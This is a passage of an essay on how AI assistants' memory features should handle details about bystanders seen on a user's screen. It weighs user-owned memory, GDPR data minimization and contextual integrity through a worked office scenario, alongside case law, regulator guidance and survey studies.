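**The provider is not exempt.** Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. Maya's exemption, if she has one, therefore does not extend to the company that hosts her assistant's memory. The company's software selects, rewrites and retrieves the notes, which answers the possible objection that the company only rents her storage space.

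The philosopher Orestis Palermos proposes that only the owner should have access to an extended mind. Clowes and colleagues object that a cloud company would have to monitor how people use their files to learn which ones count as part of a mind, which would itself invade their privacy. The company could avoid this problem by locking itself out of every user's memory store. That would protect Maya's privacy from the company, but she could still read anything her store held about Priya.

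**Assistants remember differently from people.** An assistant can keep every detail for years, while human memory fades. It can also find all the entries about Priya at once, which would be slow in a paper diary. Frazier and Joseph warn that the longer memories last, the more likely someone is to misuse, subpoena or steal them.

The best reply is that Maya's mailbox is already permanent and searchable, so a copy of an email adds little. This is true of a plain archive, but it is less convincing when the assistant combines a calendar entry with an email from another month, or brings up Priya's illness when Maya asks about staffing. An expiry date would make the assistant forget more like a person does, but it would also delete some facts that Maya still needs.

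**The user often hasn't decided anything.** This is the most damaging objection because it uses the view's own standard. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote nearly all of the memories in their sample without a detected request, whereas Otto wrote his own notebook. Feng and Liu (2025), in *Redefining External Memory in the AI Era*, argue that personalized AI changes what external memory is, because an agent now constructs what a person traditionally had to record intentionally. To support this, they compiled a dataset that includes five years of continuous audio, and they report that AI systems can reconstruct a person's beliefs and other attitudes from such material. This shift is a problem for the notebook argument because other people presumably speak throughout those five years of audio, and the owner did not choose to write down each thing they said.

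A defender can answer that turning memory on is itself a decision, much as hiring a secretary is a decision to let someone take notes. That seems fair for facts about the user and for facts about others that the user brings up, but it is much less convincing for something on the screen that the user never noticed. Van Mil and Quintais face a similar difficulty over who counts as a *controller*, whoever decides why and how personal data are processed. They argue that the owner of a voice assistant shares control over a guest's data, but consider this debatable when the device recorded the guest by accident.

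The view supports a stricter rule than current products follow, under which the assistant would save a detail about a third party only when the user asks for it or approves it. But Frazier and Joseph expect that users who face a question after every prompt will stop using the agent or accept everything, as many do with cookie banners. Asking only about other people, perhaps once at the end of a task, would mean fewer questions, but users would still be tempted to click "yes".

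### Does on-device storage answer the objections?

Advocates of user-owned memory often want it to stay on the user's own device, which would address much of the first objection. If Priya's entry never reaches a company, the company can't read it, train on it or lose it in a breach. But the model that reads and writes the notes also has to run locally, or at least somewhere the provider can't look. Chronicle doesn't meet this condition, because it stores its summaries locally but relies on OpenAI's servers to write them.

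The maker of an assistant that runs locally may still have some legal responsibility. Under the European guidance that van Mil and Quintais describe, a company can be a controller without having access to the data if it decisively influences the purposes and essential means of the processing. A company that designs a local assistant to capture the screen every few seconds might meet that test. Local storage may not protect the user either, since Ryneš kept his recordings locally and still lost the household exemption.

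Local memory may also fall under another European law, the ePrivacy Directive. Zhang and Zhu (2026) argue in *Memory as cookies* that local memory meets the criteria of the directive's cookie rule, which requires the user's consent before anyone stores or reads information on a device, unless a service the user requested strictly needs it. They worry that the extra burden could push companies back toward cloud designs that intrude more on privacy. The rule also doesn't protect bystanders, because it requires only Maya's consent.

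On-device storage barely addresses the other two objections. A local archive is just as permanent and searchable as a remote one, and it can fill up just as easily without anyone requesting it. Local storage mainly protects against outsiders, but the person most likely to treat Priya differently because of her illness is her manager, who owns the laptop.

### The four items

The view works best for the sister's new number. Address books are the classic household record, and people who send relatives a new number want them to save it. The assistant could offer to update the contact, and Maya would almost certainly agree.

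Recording Tom's allergy is nearly as easy to justify ethically. A considerate host would write it down, and Tom benefits if Maya does. It is harder to justify legally, because the note is health data that she would use at work. If she is acting for her employer, the employer is probably the data controller and would need its own justification for keeping the note.

The resignation is more awkward. Maya already knows about it, whatever the assistant saves, and she might reasonably want a private reminder to plan for March. But a discreet person would think about where to write it, especially if an employer or colleague can open the same account. An assistant that saves the message unprompted takes that choice away from her.

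Priya's appointment is the hardest case for this view. Under the notebook argument, Maya could have the assistant remember it out of kindness, so that she doesn't schedule a difficult meeting that afternoon. But she may not have read the entry. If the assistant saves it automatically, Maya hasn't made the decision. If it asks, "Should I remember Priya's oncology appointment?", it tells her about the appointment. For details the user may have missed, the assistant therefore needs a default that doesn't depend on asking her.

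## The case for keeping only what the task needs

The legal principle of *data minimization* offers such a default. It allows organizations to use only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. An assistant that followed it would keep a detail about someone else only if the task required it. Maya's assistant has to know which evenings her team is free, but it can work that out without keeping the word "oncology". It also doesn't have to ask Maya about the entry or guess how Priya feels about it.

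People already hold human visitors to a similar standard. Most people wouldn't mind if a plumber fixing their sink saw the letters on the kitchen table, but they would mind if he wrote down what the letters contained.

### Purpose, necessity and time

The view takes its legal form from Article 5 of the GDPR, *Principles relating to processing of personal data*. Three of its rules bear on memory:

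- Article 5(1)(b), on purpose limitation, requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them.
- Article 5(1)(c), on data minimization, requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes.
- Article 5(1)(e), on storage limitation, lets organizations keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require.

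The assistant has to identify the purpose first, because the purpose determines what information it needs and how long to keep it. To book a team dinner, for example, it needs people's free evenings and any dietary restrictions until the dinner is over.

Necessity also limits the level of detail. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Principles of Data Protection*, advises organizations to process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. For the booking, the assistant needs to store only that Priya is busy on Wednesday, not that she has an oncology follow-up. Removing names can help too, but if everyone on a team of six knows that Tom can't eat peanuts, a note that "one guest can't eat peanuts" does little to hide his identity.

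These rules also cover data that comes from someone other than the person it describes. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), as amended, explicitly applies purpose limitation to data collected "whether from the data subject or otherwise". Priya's entry reached the assistant through Maya's screen, so it falls under "or otherwise".

Article 25 of the GDPR requires systems to be designed so that, by default, they process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This duty covers how much data a system collects, how far it processes them, how long it stores them and who can access them. For a memory feature, that means what it saves, whether it combines notes, when notes expire, and which people and tasks can use them. A feature that saves freely and relies on the user to delete the excess later is hard to reconcile with this article.

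### Why a memory write needs its own justification

The GDPR defines "processing" broadly enough to include reading a screen, so even a glance at Priya's calendar needs a justification. The glance is fairly easy to justify because the assistant can't find a free evening for the dinner without looking at the calendar. Saving an entry to memory serves a different purpose, which is to help with requests that Maya hasn't made yet, so the dinner doesn't justify still having the entry in June.

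Article 6(4) lists what an organization should consider when it wants to use data for a new purpose without consent. The factors include the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the data were collected, their sensitivity, the possible consequences for the person, and any safeguards. Nearly all of these weigh against reusing Priya's entry. A dinner has little to do with a later staffing decision, she has no relationship with the assistant's provider, the data concern her health, and she could lose a project.

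A memory note is also easier to regulate than knowledge in a model's weights. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) points out that saved memories usually sit in storage that a company can search, much like a conventional database, so duties to correct, delete and secure personal information fit them fairly well. A fact about someone else can also corrupt the user's own record. In the paper's example, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system concludes that the user is no longer allergic. Keeping less about the friend would have protected the user too.

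### Finding a legal basis

An organization that stores personal data also needs one of the legal bases in Article 6. For a user's own data, that basis is often the user's contract with the provider. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) accept this for processing needed to carry out a registered user's request. But the contract basis applies only to data about someone who is a party to the contract. Priya has no contract with the provider, and she hasn't consented either.

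That leaves Article 6(1)(f), which covers processing necessary for someone's legitimate interests. The CJEU applies a three-part test, and the organization has to pass every part:

1. **There must be a legitimate interest.** Maya wants an assistant that remembers useful things, and the provider wants to sell one. Article 6(1)(f) counts the interests of third parties as well as those of the controller, so this part is easy to pass.
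2. **The processing must be necessary for that interest.** If something less intrusive would work about as well, the organization has to use it. The reason for Priya's absence fails here. Tom's allergy may pass, since nobody can choose a safe restaurant without knowing about it.
3. **The person's interests must not override it.** What the person could reasonably expect matters here. Tom presumably mentioned his allergy so that people would act on it. The colleague who is resigning asked Maya to keep his message to herself.

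Health data must also satisfy Article 9, which prohibits processing special-category data unless an exception applies. The exceptions don't include legitimate interests. They do include explicit consent, but to get it someone would have to ask Priya about an appointment she may not know they have seen. The exception for vital interests applies only when the person is incapable of consenting. Other exceptions cover medical care, legal claims and obligations under employment law. None of these applies to a team dinner, though the exception for legal claims could support some of the harassment records that users have good reason to keep.

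Article 9 also makes an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but a calendar that colleagues can open does not qualify. The article therefore leaves a provider or employer almost no grounds to keep a bystander's health data. Keeping a note of Tom's allergy requires his explicit consent, even though the note would benefit him.

Read literally, Article 9 applies even when an assistant only looks at sensitive data. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A screenshot looks very much like such a set. On this reading, a provider that acts as a controller would need an exception before its assistant could even look at Maya's calendar. That is much stricter than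 the view defended here, which allows the assistant to look and restricts what it keeps. The literal reading would also make most screen-reading assistants unlawful in Europe, which may be why lawmakers are now considering a change.

### Schrems and unlimited reuse

The CJEU applied data minimization to long-term profiles in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024). Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had accepted the terms Meta introduced for Facebook in 2018. According to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024), he said he regularly received advertisements aimed at gay people and invitations to related events.

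The CJEU ruled that a platform may not combine and analyze all the personal data it obtains, whether from the person concerned or from third parties, to target advertisements without a time limit or any distinction between kinds of data. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, but the CJEU held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation to personalize advertising.

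The ruling sets no maximum number of months, and it concerns advertising, which the EDPB never regards as a service the user has requested. A provider could reply that Maya did ask for an assistant with a memory. That distinction is fair for data about Maya but weaker for data about Priya, who requested nothing. A store that keeps every kind of detail about her with no time limit has both features the CJEU objected to.

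Companies may also come to use assistants' memories directly for advertising. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. When both memory and ad personalization are on, the system can use past chats and stored memories to select advertisements. A note about Priya's appointment could then affect which advertisements Maya sees. The same design in Europe would be much closer to the facts of Schrems.

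### User, employer or provider?

With a personal account, the provider designs the software that selects the notes and decides how long to keep them, so it is very likely a controller for at least part of the memory system. Maya may fall under the household exemption, although her use of the notes at work makes that doubtful.

If Maya's employer deploys the assistant, the employer is normally the controller, because it decides what the assistant is for and which data it can reach. The provider is then a *processor*, a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf. The EDPB gives the example of a bank whose customers manage their accounts through a voice assistant. The bank is the controller for that service and the assistant's designer is its processor. If the designer also uses the data to improve its speech recognition, it becomes a controller for that purpose. A note about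 Priya could therefore have two controllers, her employer for storing it and the provider for training on it.

Deployment by an employer has advantages for her. It removes any doubt about whether the household exemption applies, and the employer can switch memory off or set a short retention period for everyone. But the note becomes a company record. Priya's employer would hold health data where its personnel department would never have put it, and an administrator might be able to read about the resignation before the colleague announces it. Tom's consent is also less reliable, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

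The case in between is the most complicated. If Maya uploads a work screenshot to her personal account, her employer is still responsible for its staff's data but has no contract controlling what the provider does with that data.

### Accidental users and background voices

The EDPB guidelines are the closest official guidance on incidental observation. They distinguish registered users, people who knowingly talk to someone else's device, and "accidental users", who make a request without realizing it, for example by saying the phrase that wakes the assistant without knowing it is listening. If a company learns that its assistant has captured data by accident, it must check that it has a legal basis for each purpose and otherwise delete the data. When a reviewer finds a recording that began with a mistaken activation, the EDPB recommends immediately deleting the recording and "all the associated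 data". For a modern assistant, this seems to include derived copies.

Priya is more like a person whose voice a microphone picks up in the background than an accidental user, because she never spoke to the assistant or set it off. For background voices, the EDPB recommends technology that removes them before the device records them. The equivalent for a screen would be to crop or mask the image. But unlike background speech, which adds nothing to a voice command, Priya's blocked afternoon helps the assistant choose an evening, so the filter would have to keep the time of the entry and remove its title.

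Under the guidelines, the company should also delete personal data once the assistant has answered a question or carried out a command, unless it has a legal basis to keep them for a specific purpose. The EDPB rejects storing recordings until users delete them, because offering a delete button doesn't relieve the company of its duty to set a time limit. That criticism seems to apply to any memory feature that keeps notes about other people until the user removes them.

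The guidelines date from 2021, when voice assistants mostly set timers and played music. Providers now sell memory as part of the service. The EDPB accepts that personalization can be intrinsic to a service, depending on how the company promotes it and what the average person would expect. That gives providers a reasonable argument for remembering Maya's own preferences, but it doesn't give them a legal basis for remembering Priya's appointment.

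### What the British regulator expects of agents

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, published a report on AI agents in January 2026. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report is not formal guidance, but it indicates how the regulator reads the law. In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO advises organizations not to give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". It compares this to the security principle of least privilege, under which each employee or program can access only what its job requires.

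This standard is stricter than a rule about memory because it applies before the agent has seen anything. A calendar connection that shared only free and busy times would meet it, while a full screenshot would be harder to justify.

The ICO also warns that an agent can infer special-category data even when its purpose is unrelated to such data. It says organizations should either have a lawful basis and an Article 9 condition for these inferences or restrict the agent's ability to make them. People the ICO consulted were also concerned that one wrong fact in an agent's memory could affect many later decisions. Both concerns would apply if the assistant inferred from Priya's follow-up that she has cancer and stored that as a fact.

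The ICO holds organizations responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate, even though they can't fully control what an agent does. They still decide whether to use it and how much risk to accept.

### How far the Digital Omnibus has gone

European law on these points may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a new Article 88c of the GDPR would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, and a new exception, Article 9(2)(k), would cover sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets.

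The exception could also matter for assistants in daily use. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides on the negotiations, describes it as allowing "incidental or residual" processing of sensitive data in developing or operating AI. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked for its scope to be clarified. Under the Commission's draft, a company would have to take steps to avoid collecting such data, and remove any it identified unless that took disproportionate effort. The exception would help a provider justify letting its assistant glance at Priya's calendar much more than letting it keep a note about what it saw, because deleting one readable memory entry takes hardly any effort.

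In April 2026, the member states' draft rejected Article 88c, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as settled. But on October 21, the Council of the EU announced an agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to noyb's *AI*, this position brings the article back as Article 88bis, and companies would generally have an overriding legitimate interest when they process data in the context of AI. This is a critic's reading, since noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, strongly opposes the change. Even on that reading, the change concerns the legal basis, and a company would still have to respect Article 5's limits on purpose and storage time.

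None of this was law when the member states agreed, and the final text could still look quite different. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data and that final negotiations must wait for the European Parliament to settle its position. noyb's *Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments that members had tabled on the GDPR and ePrivacy.

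### California and Maryland

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but several states have data minimization rules. The California Consumer Privacy Act requires a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which the business collected it, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context.

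This gives businesses some freedom, since they write the disclosures. But California's regulations also require the purpose to match the reasonable expectations of the person whose information it is, which depend partly on that person's relationship with the business. The oncology entry is about Priya, so her expectations are the relevant ones, and she has no relationship with the company that runs Maya's assistant. The law also protects employees, so appearing in a work calendar doesn't exclude her.

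The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act is stricter about sensitive data. A company may collect or process such data only where this is "strictly necessary" to provide a specific product or service requested by the person the data describe. Maya, not Priya, requested the assistant, so the rule, taken literally, bars the company from keeping Priya's health data, however useful they might be to Maya.

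Two definitions weaken Maryland's rule. One excludes people acting in an employment context, and a company could argue that this exclusion covers anything in a work calendar. The other limits consumer health data to data that a company *uses* to identify someone's health status. The law may therefore be stricter about a memory note that Priya has cancer, which would probably meet that definition, than about an unread calendar entry in a screenshot, which might not.

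### Necessary for what?

The main objection to minimization is that a general assistant has no fixed purpose. A parking app needs a number plate and a payment card, so a request for the user's contacts is clearly excessive. An assistant might have to plan a dinner today and a reorganization tomorrow. If its purpose is "to help with whatever the user asks", Tom's allergy, the sister's number, the resignation and even Priya's treatment could all be necessary, and minimization excludes almost nothing.

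The ICO lists overly broad purposes among the new risks of agents. Some of the people it consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent can access for each purpose. Others preferred to give agents wider access from the start, because context helps them learn and personalize their work. The second group has a point, since much of a general assistant's value comes from connections the user didn't think to ask for.

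One reply is that such a purpose isn't specific enough to be lawful. In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, the EDPB's predecessor gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. This rules out the vaguest wording, but a company with good lawyers can replace one vague purpose with many specific ones.

A better reply is to set a separate purpose for each task. The assistant would attach a purpose and an expiry date to every note about someone else, and it would keep only notes that matched a current task. For the dinner, it could store "team dinner on Thursday: one guest has a peanut allergy; delete on Friday". If Maya organizes meals every month, she could create a longer-lasting purpose called "team meals", and the assistant could ask her once a year whether it still applies.

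Someone still has to choose the purpose, and a helpful model might choose one as broad as "may be useful for future planning". Requiring every purpose to name a task the user has given would prevent the worst cases. Benchmarks such as AgentDAM are meant to test whether models can then judge what the task needs.

Some tasks also have no end. If Maya tells an agent to keep her calendar in order, each week it will need to know when Priya is available. An expiry date does little here, but the limit on detail still works, because the agent never needs to know why Priya is away.

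The hardest cases are details whose importance appears only later, such as the first hostile message in a campaign of harassment. But the assistant can usually find the message again where it first saw it. If a user later asks for a record of what one person has sent her, the assistant can search her mailbox. This ability to look again is probably the best practical argument for keeping only what the task needs, and it applies to much of what an assistant sees on a screen. The argument is less convincing for a notification that disappears or a message that the sender later deletes.

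### Applying it to the screenshot

The colleague's resignation is the simplest item, because the assistant doesn't need it to book a dinner and so should not save it to memory. If Maya later wants help planning for March, she can bring it up herself and decide how much to say.

The assistant needs to know only that Priya is busy at a certain time, and only until it has booked the table. It should never store the word "oncology" in memory. Once the table is booked, it should also delete the record of her blocked afternoon, because her calendar will still show it if another task needs it.

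Minimization can exclude useful information, such as the sister's new number. The assistant doesn't need it for the dinner, so a strict assistant would ignore it, although Maya and her sister would almost certainly want it saved. The assistant could still offer to update the contact while the notification is on the screen. If Maya agrees, updating it is a new task with its own purpose, and the number belongs in her address book, where she can see it.

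Tom's allergy is harder. The assistant needs it to choose the restaurant, and should probably pass it on as "one guest has a peanut allergy", without his name. The note should expire on Friday, when its purpose ends. But there will be another dinner, and a system that deletes the allergy each time relies on Maya to remember it, which is risky when a mistake could put Tom in hospital. The obvious solution is for Maya to ask Tom whether her assistant may keep the allergy for team meals. If he agrees, she has a specific purpose and the explicit consent that Article 9 requires, although that consent would carry less weight if their employer ran the assistant.

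## The case for following the norms of the original setting

Under data minimization, the assistant would ignore the sister's new number, even though she sent it so that Maya would save it. The assistant could also remember Priya's illness once Maya has a task that calls for it, such as deciding who can take on extra work in the spring. Both results seem wrong, because data minimization depends on what the user is doing and hardly at all on the terms on which the other person shared the detail.

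Another answer is that the assistant should treat a detail about someone according to the norms of the setting it came from. People already do this. Someone who hears about a resignation in confidence keeps quiet about it, and a host who hears about a guest's allergy tells the cook. This answer draws on the theory of *contextual integrity*, which holds that sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the information's social setting.

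### Privacy as appropriate flow

Nissenbaum (2004) introduced the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with public surveillance. Theories that protect secrets or private places do not easily account for objections to a street camera, which records only what any passer-by could see. She argued that every setting, including a public one, has norms about information. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains her two kinds of norms. Norms of appropriateness cover what people reveal in a setting, so a patient tells a doctor about her body but not her salary. Norms of distribution cover where the information may go next.

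Helen Nissenbaum's 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, describes privacy as "a right to appropriate flow of personal information". The social research textbook *Bit by Bit* gives an example in section 6.6.3, "Privacy". Many people wouldn't mind if their doctor sent their records to another doctor, but they would mind if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

Five parameters describe a flow:

1. the **sender**;
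2. the **recipient**;
3. the **subject**, the person the information is about;
4. the **information type**, such as a diagnosis or a salary;
5. the **transmission principle**, the condition under which the information moves, such as "in confidence", "with the subject's consent" or "because the law requires it".

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues that a description is ambiguous if it omits any of the five parameters. She also defines people by their roles, so Maya is one recipient when she looks for a free evening and another when she chooses a project leader. Consent is only one possible transmission principle, so the theory doesn't reduce privacy to the subject's control.

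To judge a new practice, an evaluator first compares its information flows with the established norms of the setting. Any departure provisionally counts as a violation. The evaluator then considers whether the interests of the people affected, general ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting justify the departure. Nissenbaum favors the old norm by default because she presumes that it reflects a settled compromise between many interests.

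The last consideration, the setting's purposes, is the most distinctive. Patients who fear their records will reach employers may lie to their doctors or avoid treatment, which defeats the purpose of health care and can endanger other people too. The same purpose can favor sharing information against a patient's wishes, for instance when public health officials need it to contain a disease.

### Storage as a delayed flow

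It makes sense to treat saving a note as the first half of an information flow, even though the assistant has the same information before and after. A note matters only because something may retrieve it, and the flow ends in a later session, often with a different recipient and purpose. When the system writes the note, nobody knows what the recipient or purpose will be.

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar analysis, based on interviews with people who use assistants with memory. It concludes that memory changes the transmission principle, because something a user said for one task becomes available in every later conversation. It also points out that whatever a user tells an assistant has two recipients, the assistant and the company behind it.

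The table shows the two most sensitive items in Maya's screenshot, first as the person shared them and then as they would appear in an ordinary memory note.

| Parameter | Oncology entry as shared | Oncology entry as stored | Resignation as shared | Resignation as stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Priya | Priya | The colleague | The colleague |
| Sender | Priya, through her calendar | The assistant | The colleague | The assistant |
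| Recipient | Colleagues arranging meetings | Maya as Priya's manager; the provider | Maya, as someone he trusts | Maya; the provider; perhaps people Maya writes to |
| Information type | A medical appointment | Possibly a diagnosis | Career plans | Career plans |
| Transmission principle | For finding a free time | For any task where it seems relevant | In confidence | For any task where it seems relevant |

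For Priya, the judgment depends mainly on the recipient's role. She shared the calendar with people who needed to schedule around her, but the note could reach the person who decides what work she gets. Maya could already open the calendar and a company already hosts it, so neither is an entirely new recipient. The type of information may also change if the memory writer turns "follow-up" into "has cancer".

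The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth parameter, use, and Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Adding use would make Priya's case easier to describe, since the clearest difference is between using the entry for scheduling and using it for staffing.

The flow also fails the second step. Maya might plan better if she knew about the illness, but Priya could lose a project through no fault of her own. The shared calendar exists to coordinate people's time, and a blocked afternoon does that without a reason. If staff learned that their managers' assistants kept the reasons, they would probably start hiding their entries.

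For the resignation, the judgment depends on the transmission principle. A note that only Maya ever sees would arguably keep the confidence, much as her own memory does. But an ordinary note records the resignation without recording that it was shared in confidence, so three months later the assistant could mention the vacancy in a draft message to the team. The colleague would suffer most, but the workplace would suffer too. People warn a manager early because they trust her, and if such warnings leaked, they would wait until their formal notice and leave her less time to plan.

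### Where this differs from minimization

A detail can be useful to a task and still be wrong to keep. If Maya asks for a staffing plan, an upcoming resignation and a colleague's cancer treatment are both very useful to know about. An assistant that kept whatever was useful would remember both, even though the norms of confidences and shared calendars rule that out. European law separates usefulness from the norms of the original setting less sharply, because it also considers the context in which data was collected when someone wants to reuse it for a new purpose.

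A detail can also be useless to the task and harmless to keep. Suppose Tom's message also mentions that he just got back from Lisbon, which he has told the whole office. The trip doesn't affect the dinner, but a colleague who remembered it and asked about it would seem friendly rather than intrusive. Nissenbaum explicitly rejects a presumption against sharing or gathering information, and she doesn't accept that collecting it always violates privacy.

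Minimization still has an advantage here, because harmless details can become harmful when combined. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest reveals that the first person who ever confessed to him had committed a murder. A man later greets the priest at a party and mentions that he was the first person to confess to him. A guest who has heard both remarks now knows that the man is a murderer. A memory store collects such remarks for months, and no single norm about trips or appointments covers the combination. Few users would miss the note about Lisbon, so leaving it out is a precaution with little downside.

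### What people regard as appropriate

An assistant can follow norms only if its designers know them, and there is little research on AI memory of details about people other than the user.

One relevant survey is about users' own data. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, recruited 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and gave each of them 30 short scenarios, or *vignettes*. In every vignette, someone shares the respondent's ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven factors:

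- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurer or a large technology company;
- the recipient's location (the United States, the European Union or China);
- the purpose, such as advertising or research;
- the topic of the conversations;
- whether the respondent gave consent, received notice or heard nothing;
- whether the conversations were anonymous;
- whether they still contained identifying information.

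Respondents rated how appropriate and how worrying each use was, on scales from 0 to 100. Appropriateness averaged 37.6. Collecting data without telling the respondent lowered that score by about 4 points compared with asking in advance. Leaving in identifying information lowered it by 2 points, and failing to anonymize the conversations lowered it by 1.4. The recipient, location, purpose and topic had no detectable effect.

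This fits poorly with contextual integrity, because the recipient and the information type are two of its five parameters. It also contrasts with two earlier vignette studies by Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin, in which people responded to all five. One explanation Tran and colleagues consider is that people object to sharing chats no matter who receives them, so the other factors would make little difference. The effects they did find are small compared with the ratings' standard deviation of about 31 points.

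The survey also didn't vary the two factors that matter most for bystanders, the setting and the respondent's point of view. All the information came from chats with ChatGPT, and respondents always judged the use of their own conversations. Some vignettes involved chats about the respondent's relationships, which presumably mentioned friends and partners, but nobody rated them from those people's point of view. So the results can't show whether Priya would object to a note in Maya's assistant.

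Taheri and colleagues studied memory more directly, though with a much smaller group. They interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants. Participants often described a need without naming a condition. One had told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair but had never given the diagnosis, because it didn't seem necessary. A memory note about someone else could also record a need without naming the condition.

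Seven participants were glad that memory spared them from repeating themselves. But assistants also brought up details where they didn't belong. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning. Afterwards, whenever it suggested a glass of water, it added a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap. Another participant did research for clients, and the assistant began to treat the clients' information as the participant's own, even listing organizations where the participant didn't work. This is the study's clearest case involving third parties, and it shows that a note can be unfair to both the user and the third party.

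Two participants judged a resurfaced detail by its relevance to the current task. One of them also wanted the assistant to explain where the detail came from and why it was bringing it up. That would help bystanders too, since a label such as "from Priya's calendar" would remind Maya of the terms on which she had seen the entry. Four of the eight participants who discussed a "remember this" control for each message declined it. One of the four reasoned that nobody can specify in advance when a fact will be relevant. These are the views of a few experienced users about their own information, so they show how people reason rather than how common each opinion is.

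The closest study of bystanders, *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 293 potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in China about glasses with built-in cameras. Its six scenarios varied the place, from public to private or sensitive, and whether the people involved were strangers or acquaintances. Bystanders wanted significantly more control over sharing, and more say before recording, than wearers were willing to give. The gap widened in sensitive settings, where between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would take defensive action.

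People may react differently to a camera pointed at them than to a line in a calendar, and their answers about imagined scenarios don't always match their behavior. Still, the study suggests that an assistant shouldn't learn the norms from its users alone. If Maya judges what is acceptable the way the wearers did, she will be more permissive than Priya.

### Are there any norms for AI memory yet?

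The people who build these systems often leave the question open. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) describes an assistant that listens to conversations on behalf of one wearer and builds a lasting profile. The paper lists the consent of non-users, norms of disclosure and a retention policy as requirements it doesn't address. The public seems undecided too. In a survey of 50 people for *REMORA* (2026), a voice-based memory assistant, 92% were at least slightly concerned about a system that stores conversations, yet 64% answered "yes" or "maybe" to a consent-based listening assistant.

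Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, argues that contextual integrity (CI) fails when a practice has no norms of its own, because the evaluator has to borrow them from a similar setting. Nissenbaum did this when she judged web search by the confidentiality rules of libraries. Prégent objects that if norms get their authority from the particular setting that shaped them, they have no authority anywhere else.

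This is a serious objection to judging AI memory as a new setting, but information about bystanders mostly comes from established ones. Colleagues had norms about confidences, illness and shared calendars long before assistants could read a screen. Prégent herself does not object to judging virtual assistants in health care by the existing norms of health care. By the same reasoning, evaluators can judge an assistant used in an office by the norms of that office. Nissenbaum also now accepts that evaluators can go straight to interests, values and purposes when no earlier practice offers a fair comparison.

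Office norms don't specify how long an assistant may remember what it sees on a calendar, because they developed among people who glance at one and soon forget it. The calendar's purpose suggests a short time, but that is an argument about what the norm should be, and people could reasonably disagree with it.

### Bad customs and changing ones

A well-established norm can still be unjust. *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (van de Poel, 2022) points out that norms may last because they suit the powerful. An office might have an unwritten rule that nobody talks about a senior manager's behavior, and an assistant that followed it would help hide evidence of harassment.

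The theory's second step is meant to catch such cases, since a norm that protects a harasser serves neither the people affected nor the purposes of a workplace. The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill, whom van de Poel is answering, recommends caution about removing a norm before understanding what it is for. That caution seems right for an assistant acting unprompted, because it knows little about the office, but it is a poor reason to refuse a user who asks the assistant to save a threatening message.

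Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, worries more about how norms change. He imagines neutral judges applying the theory to disputes between companies and individuals. The judges would have to weigh values as broad as freedom, efficiency and security with no ranking among them, and each side could describe the setting in its own favor. Companies can afford to keep trying. Once a practice survives in court, people can come to take it for granted, and it then counts as the norm under the theory.

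Assistants could follow this path without any court case. If every assistant kept what it saw on a screen, people might come to expect it, and Priya's objection would start to look old-fashioned. Judging a detail by the norms that applied when the person shared it would protect only what people disclose before expectations fall. To protect later disclosures, the theory has to rely on its second step, the part Diamantis finds too vague.

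Norms also differ between places. Nissenbaum observes that people don't ask coworkers about their salaries, which is true of many American offices but not of organizations that publish everyone's pay. The theory allows for such differences, but a product with users worldwide needs some default, and a team spread across several countries may have no single norm. The best evidence is often local. If Tom and his colleagues regularly discuss their allergies in the team's group chat, that is better evidence of what Tom would accept than a national survey. Without such evidence, the stricter norm is safer, because the assistant can usually look up a detail it didn't keep but can't make someone unlearn a detail it shared.

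### What a screenshot leaves out

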